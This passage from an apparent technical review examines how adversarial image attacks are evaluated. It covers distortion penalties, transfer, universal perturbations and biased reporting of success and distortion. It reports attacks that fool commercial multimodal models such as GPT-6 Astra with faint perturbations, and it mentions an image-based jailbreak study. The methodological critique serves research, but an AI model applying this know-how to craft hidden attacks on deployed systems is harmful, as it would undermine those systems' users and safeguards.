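The L∞ penalty did best on most measures, though the L1 penalty had the best NIQE. According to the paper's text, L∞ also had the highest success rate, but in its own figures L2's rate is 0.4 points higher. The paper reports results for each penalty at only one setting, so some of the differences could reflect how strongly each one acted. A full sweep of weights for all three would be a fairer test.

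### Comparing attacks at equal success

Stronger attacks often change images more visibly than weaker ones at the same budget. Dai and colleagues argue that the apparent conflict between transfer and a faint perturbation arises because researchers compare weak attacks with strong ones in this way. At 16/255, PGD has an LPIPS of 0.155 and succeeds 32% of the time, while OPS has an LPIPS of 0.293 and succeeds 96% of the time.

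They therefore varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success. The stronger attacks reached PGD's 32% at much smaller budgets, and their pictures then scored better than PGD's on the reported measures. The budgets needed for a success rate of about 50% show how large the effect can be:

| Attack | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 22/255 | 20/255 |
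| MDCSMEF | 6/255 | 6/255 |

Replacing MI-FGSM with MDCSMEF cut the required budget by almost three quarters, while adding the penalty cut it by a tenth or not at all. The penalty can still make the picture look better at the same budget.

The M-Attack-V2 results on commercial models support the argument. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded more often than M-Attack did at 16/255 on four of the five models, and its changes had an average L2 size about a third smaller. The exception was Gemini 3.8 Flash, where M-Attack-V2 succeeded 69% of the time and M-Attack 88%.

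Dai and colleagues also compared their method with three attacks designed to be hard to see, this time using a vision transformer as the surrogate. At a success rate of about 63%, LPIPS was 0.156 for CAME, 0.162 for TESSER and 0.320 for PS Attack, compared with 0.113 for penalised MDCSMEF and 0.042 for penalised OPS. Much of this difference probably comes from the strong base attacks. At 16/255, the penalty itself lowered LPIPS by an average of 7.1% across three attacks on this surrogate, compared with 12.2% for the same three on ResNet-50.

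The argument is a convincing criticism of comparisons at one budget, but the trade-off remains. Along any one attack's curve, a fainter perturbation still succeeds less often. MDCSMEF's success rate falls from 81% at 16/255 to 50% at 6/255, and the penalised MI-FGSM's rises from 44% at 16/255 to 50% at 20/255. A better attack moves the whole curve, but an attacker who already has the best one available must still give up some success to reduce distortion further.

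The experiment's design also makes the gains less certain. The success rate includes the surrogate, to which the attack has full access. If MI-FGSM fooled the surrogate every time, its success on the other seven models was about 34.7% without the penalty and 36.2% with it. Dai and colleagues also chose a separate weight for each attack, from 0.25 for PGD to 3.9 for OPS, by looking for the best visibility scores on the same 1,000 pictures they used for the final results. This probably makes the penalised versions look somewhat better than they are, but the improvement in LPIPS for MI-FGSM is so large that selection alone is unlikely to explain it.

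The last weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that no people judged the pictures. The viewer study of M-Attack gives some indirect support. At the same budget, AnyAttack's pictures looked more altered to viewers than M-Attack's, although AnyAttack is the weaker attack on all five commercial models. A stronger attack therefore need not be more visible.

### L2 size and transfer

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) argued in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* that some attacks transfer better than others with the same L∞ budget partly because they use more of it. With a limit of 16 levels out of 255, PGD's typical change (root mean square) was about 7 levels, while versions with momentum reached about 12.

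Chen and colleagues ran seven optimisation methods on four surrogates and tested the resulting images on nine other models. They stopped each run at the same surrogate loss, so that no method could transfer better just by attacking the surrogate harder. The methods with larger L2 distances generally transferred better. When they added a term that rewarded distance from the carrier image, the reverse of a penalty, transfer improved in every case. When they instead stopped every attack at a typical change of 15 levels, nearly all the methods transferred about equally well.

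The last test is weaker than it looks because the perturbations can differ in little except which values go up and which go down. With a limit of 16 levels and a typical change of 15, nearly every value has to change by close to the limit. The seven methods also used similar gradients and differed mainly in how they turned those gradients into steps.

Newer attacks that choose better directions can succeed more often with a smaller change. On GPT-6 Astra at 16/255, SSA-CWA has a typical change of about 15.6 levels and succeeds 11% of the time, while M-Attack-V2 has a typical change of 11.2 levels and succeeds 68% of the time. Dai and colleagues' penalty reduced MI-FGSM's typical change by about a quarter without lowering its success. L2 size therefore helps explain differences between closely related attacks, but a larger perturbation is only one way to improve transfer. Similarly, the L1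 attacks under a cap kept most of their success when the change was spread over many values instead of a few.

### One pattern for every picture

A *universal perturbation* is a single pattern that the attacker adds to any picture. It cannot adapt to each image's nearest boundary, so it usually needs more distortion than a perturbation made for one picture. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, searched for such patterns with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate patterns, combines the best ones and adds random changes. Each candidate's score is

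misclassification rate − λ · max(0, ‖δ‖ − ε)

The penalty is zero unless the pattern's L2 norm exceeds ε, which shrinks from 85 to 35 over 64 generations. Large patterns can therefore survive early in the search but lose to smaller ones later.

The norm fell from about 110 to about 40, while the misclassification rate stayed high. In the example that Wang and colleagues illustrate, it rose from 51.6% to 54.7%, a difference of two pictures in a batch of 64. They computed the pattern on GoogLeNet alone and also tested it on two other classifiers:

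| Classifier | Accuracy without the pattern | Accuracy with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 58.2% |

The final pattern had a mean squared error below 50 on the 0-to-255 scale, or a typical change of at most about 7 levels. An earlier genetic attack left GoogLeNet with 44.6% accuracy at a mean squared error of 394, or a typical change of about 20 levels.

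These results show that the starting patterns were much larger than necessary, but the penalty may not be the only reason they shrank. The algorithm also set some pixel changes to zero whenever a pattern exceeded the limit, and it did not automatically carry the best candidate into the next generation. Wang and colleagues found that keeping the best candidate had left the search stuck on a large early pattern. They ran no comparison without the penalty, so how much it contributed to the reduction is unknown.

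## How results are reported and compared

Wang and colleagues' experiment lacks a run without the penalty, and published results have other gaps too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) points out that some papers report a success rate at a fixed budget and others a median perturbation size, so readers cannot compare their results directly.

### The usual formats

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, calls the success rate the primary measure for attacks on classifiers. Papers often report it at a single budget, such as 8/255, which doesn't show how often the attack succeeds at smaller budgets. A low rate can mean that the model is resistant or that the attack is faulty. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues also measured success with no limit on distortion, to help find faulty attacks. Such an attack should succeed on nearly every image, but one program they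 tested succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images.

Model rankings can also change with the distortion budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* took models trained to resist attack and ranked them at ten different budgets. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places across those budgets. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

Papers usually report a minimum-norm attack's mean or median distortion, but often calculate it only over the images on which the attack succeeds. This can make a weak attack appear to need little distortion.

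A full trade-off curve shows success and distortion together, but not which images the attack fooled. Two attacks with identical curves could each fool a different half of the images at some budget. A curve also covers only one measure of distortion. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under L∞ in *Adversarial Frontiers* ranked in the bottom half under L0, L1 and L2.

Many papers also print a table of average SSIM or LPIPS scores beside a few example pictures. The averages hide the wide variation between images that RAID found. The authors may also have picked the pictures that looked best, which a fixed rule for choosing examples prevents. Carlini and Wagner showed the first test image of each digit, and Zhang and colleagues showed the MNIST image that each attack had distorted most.

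### Averages that leave out failures

Carlini and Wagner's comparison of attack losses contains a clear example of the problem. The table gives the average L2 distance of successful attacks on MNIST, with success rates in brackets.

| Attack loss | Easiest wrong digit | Random wrong digit | Hardest wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge on the scores | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| Hinge on the probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |

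The average distortion for the hinge on the probabilities leaves out the images on which the attack failed. As the task gets harder, the attack fails on more of the difficult images, so the average falls even though a harder task should require more distortion. On the hardest targets, the average is less than half that of the hinge on the scores, but this doesn't show that the hinge on the probabilities needs less distortion.

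Another result in the same comparison supports this explanation. When Carlini and Wagner ran the hinge on the probabilities but instead kept pixel values valid by clipping them after every step, success on the hardest targets rose from 18% to 53%, and the average distance rose from 2.93 to 18.90.

An invented example shows how to correct for the missing failures. Suppose an attack needs perturbations of length at least 2, 3, 6, 9 and 10 to succeed on five images. Attack A finds the smallest perturbation for each image. Attack B succeeds only on the easiest image, with a perturbation of length 3 instead of 2.

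| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 20% |
| Mean distance, successes only | 6 | 3 |
| Median distance, failures counted as infinite | 6 | infinite |
| Mean distance on images that both attacks fooled | 2 | 3 |

Attack B can be worse than attack A on every image and still have half its mean distance if the mean leaves out failures. Counting failures as infinitely distant and taking the median corrects the ranking. If neither attack succeeds on half the images, both medians are infinite, and a lower percentile, such as the distance at which an attack succeeds on 10% of images, is more useful.

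Comparing only the images on which both attacks succeeded also corrects the ranking. These are mostly easy images, so the comparison should be reported with the success rates. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* used it to check whether capping the largest changes lowered the perceptual distances. At the selected caps on ResNet-50, the median DISTS distance fell by 62% for one attack and 33% for another. The paired comparisons also showed decreases, so a change in which images the attacks succeeded on does not explain the result.

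Averaging distortion only over successful attacks is a formal convention as well as a habit. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) defines both average distortion and average SSIM over only the images on which the attack succeeded. Anyone using those definitions has to report the success rate beside them.

### The operating characteristic

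In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and colleagues combine success and distortion in a curve they call the operating characteristic:

1. Keep only the N test images that the model classifies correctly before the attack.
2. Run the attack on each one and record the distortion of every success.
3. For each distance D, count the successes with a distortion of at most D and divide by N.

In the five-image example, attack A's curve reaches 20% at a distance of 2, 60% at 6 and 100% at 10. Attack B's curve reaches 20% at 3 and stays there. The calculation divides by all N images, so failed attacks lower the curve instead of being left out.

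When an attack has a fixed distortion budget, Zhang and colleagues run it at several budgets, count an image as a success if any run fools the model, and record the smallest successful distortion. With only a few budgets, the curve rises in steps. The procedure gives the attack several tries at each image, but they consider the comparison with Carlini and Wagner's attack fair because that attack takes more computation.

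The curve matters most when one attack has a lower average distortion and the other a higher success rate. Zhang and colleagues tested images made for Inception v3 on a version of the model that first filters its input. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 82% of images, with an average distance of 4.75, and the smoothed version succeeded on 68%, with an average of 2.91. We can't tell from these figures which attack is better at a given distortion, because the smoothed attack may have failed on the images that needed more distortion.

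### AttackBench's optimality score

AttackBench reduces each attack's curve to one number by comparing it with the best results that any tested attack achieved. Cinà and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Run every attack on the same model and images, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Record the smallest successful perturbation found. For a fixed-budget attack, search for the smallest budget that works on each image.
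2. Plot the model's accuracy against the distortion allowed, and find the area under the curve. A stronger attack lowers accuracy sooner, so its area is smaller.
3. For each image, take the smallest distortion that any attack found. Together these form an imaginary best attack, with its own curve. Let ε₀ be the distance at which that curve reaches zero.
4. Compare the areas up to ε₀:

score = (ρε₀ − attack's area) / (ρε₀ − best attack's area)

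Here ρ is the model's accuracy before any attack. (The printed formula has the accuracy at ε₀ instead, but the text describes this term as the accuracy on unaltered images.) A score of 1 means the attack matched the best known result on every image. The attack's global score is its average score over several models.

In the five-image example, attack A is also the best attack, so ε₀ is 10. A's area is 6 and B's is 8.6, so B scores (10 − 8.6) / (10 − 6) = 0.35. In effect, a failure counts as a success at distance ε₀, so the score stays finite and still reflects the failure.

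One very resistant image can make a mediocre attack look nearly optimal. Suppose attack C succeeds on all five images, but its perturbations are always 50% longer than necessary, so it scores 0.68. If the hardest image needed a distance of 50 instead of 10, C would score 0.94, even though its perturbations would still be 50% longer than necessary. Small differences between high scores may therefore correspond to large differences in distortion on most images.

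AttackBench also found that an attack's score can depend heavily on its implementation. On CIFAR-10 under L1, one library's version of APGD scored 90.9% and another's scored 26%. The weaker version used five random starts instead of one, and all five shared the same 2,000 passes, so it ran out of passes before trying smaller budgets.

The limit of 2,000 passes affects penalised attacks too. The search for a constant in Carlini and Wagner's attack normally takes far more passes than that, so Cinà and colleagues shortened it. The resulting scores measure how the attack performs under the limit rather than at its best.

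*Adversarial Frontiers* uses the same score in 2026, and its results show how much the choice of format can matter. Under L∞, its largest team of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of 13 test models when scored over the whole curve, but on only five at AutoAttack's usual budget. The whole-curve comparison put AutoAttack at some disadvantage because it does not search for the smallest perturbation, so the paper had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten budgets and joining the results with straight lines.

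### Details that change the numbers

Papers report perturbation sizes on a 0-to-255 or a 0-to-1 pixel scale, and some mix the two. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) gives sizes from 8 to 80 on the 0-to-255 scale, which are 0.03 to 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) states that its budgets are identical with and without compression, but its default settings list 2/255 for PGD alone and 0.02, about 5/255, for PGD after JPEG compression. Its comparisons may have used values other than these defaults.

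Image size matters most for L2. The usual L2 budgets in *Adversarial Frontiers* are 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet. If the change is spread evenly, a budget of 0.5 changes each value in a 32 × 32 picture by 2.3 levels out of 255, while a budget of 3.0 changes each value in a 224 × 224 picture by only 2.0 levels.

Guo and colleagues divide each distance by the length of the carrier image, so the same perturbation gets a smaller value on a brighter image. On a 224 × 224 picture, a perturbation of length 2 gives 0.010 if every pixel value is 0.5 and 0.052 if every pixel value is 0.1.

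The reported size of a change depends on whether it is measured before or after preprocessing. Many ImageNet classifiers subtract an average from each colour value and then divide by about 0.225, which turns a change of 8/255, or 0.031, into 0.14. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* avoids confusion by measuring every distance on the original 0-to-1 values and treating the rescaling as part of the classifier. Resizing causes a similar problem, because a distance measured on the model's small input does not describe the change to the full-size photograph.

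Rounding to whole pixel values can erase a very small perturbation. If the change in the retriever example had been spread evenly, rounding would have restored the original photograph. SuperDeepFool's median distance of 0.09 on ResNet-50 is enough to change at most 526 of the picture's 150,528 values by one level each. A paper with distances this small needs to report whether the images still fooled the model after rounding.

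Rounding pixel values matters much less for large changes. Carlini and Wagner note that it rarely affects the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.1, which is about 25 levels. Their own perturbations were much smaller, so they counted successes only after rounding.

*Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a study of methods that identify which generator made a picture, is an example of careful current practice. It saved every attacked picture as an 8-bit PNG, which loses no further detail, then recalculated PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and the attack results from the saved files. It also checked that all 6,400 pictures were still within their budgets.

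JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may include some of the perturbation. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often restored the correct label after a small one-step attack, but not after a larger one. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) found that JPEG compression easily removed DeepFool's minimal perturbations. The attack with the smallest distortion in a table may therefore be the least likely to work after the image is saved as a JPEG.

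**The success criterion.** *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) calculates the attack success rate only over images the model classified correctly before the attack, but calculates accuracy under attack over all images. Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 images and an attack fools it on 400 of those 800. The success rate is 50% and the accuracy under attack is 40%. Counting every wrong answer as a success would give a success rate of 60%, because it would include the 200 images the model got wrong without an attack. Those 200 images would also count as zeros in the average distortion.

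**Restarts.** Running an attack several times and keeping the best result can raise its success rate. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, five runs instead of one raised an uncapped attack's success on ResNet-50 from 88.7% to 92.4%. The opposite happened in AttackBench, where the extra starts used up a fixed number of passes. The number of restarts is therefore hard to interpret without the total computation.

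Perturbations are often too faint to see in print, so papers amplify them. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* labels its pictures as amplified 8 or 16 times. Zhang and colleagues stretched each colour of each perturbation to fill the range from 0 to 1. This can make a perturbation of one level look as strong as one of 16 levels, so they printed the distortion beside each picture.

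### A fair test of a penalty

To show that a penalty made an attack less visible, a paper first has to give λ and the exact formula it multiplies. On a 224 × 224 colour picture, λ = 1 on the squared L2 norm is equivalent to λ = 150,528 on the mean squared error, because the mean divides the squared norm by the picture's 150,528 values. If the pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the equivalent weight on the squared norm is 65,025 times smaller.

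The starting point, the number and size of steps, and the stopping rule matter just as much. As the linear example showed, the same penalty could look useless in a paper whose attack starts from the carrier image but essential in one whose attack starts from noise.

The most important comparison is a run with λ = 0 and everything else unchanged, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. When Zhang and colleagues added smoothing to Carlini and Wagner's attack, they also switched to clipping to keep pixel values valid, so the two attacks differed in more than smoothing. The switch probably does not explain why the smoothed attack had less distortion, because Carlini and Wagner had found that clipping inside the loss increased distortion on MNIST. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* acknowledges a similar problem with SLIDE, one of its three attacks. The capped and uncapped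 versions used different projection methods, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the cap.

A run without the penalty but with a smaller budget is also necessary, to show whether the penalty does more than a smaller budget would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack at 16/255 succeeds 60% of the time with an LPIPS of 0.15 when penalised, and 62% of the time with an LPIPS of 0.25 when not. If the unpenalised attack at 10/255 also reaches 60% with an LPIPS of 0.15, a smaller budget achieves the same result as the penalty. If it reaches only 45% at that LPIPS, the penalty gained 15 percentage points at the same measured distortion. Dai and colleagues included comparisons of this kind for MI-FGSM. Comparing at several budgets gives a stronger test than comparing at one.

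Choosing λ by the visibility scores it produces on the test images can bias the result, as Dai and colleagues' choice of weights may have done. Researchers can avoid this by choosing λ on separate images. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* instead reduced the risk by choosing its caps from success rates alone before using LPIPS and DISTS to compare the pictures.

### Low measured distortion and imperceptibility

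Even a fair test of a penalty shows only that the measured distortion is low. A paper that calls its images imperceptible also needs to test them on viewers and report whether the viewers saw the original, how long they looked, and how often they flagged unaltered pictures.

Many papers treat low measured distortion as equivalent to human imperceptibility. Guo and colleagues list average distortion and SSIM under "data imperceptibility" and describe images with lower distortion or higher SSIM as more imperceptible. Mia and Amini (2025) call their images imperceptible in the abstract of *JaiLIP*, but their table gives an SSIM of 0.474, lower than the 0.598 for a baseline with a budget of 16/255. By contrast, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* states that its lower LPIPS and DISTS values support a claim of lower measured distortion, "not of human imperceptibility".
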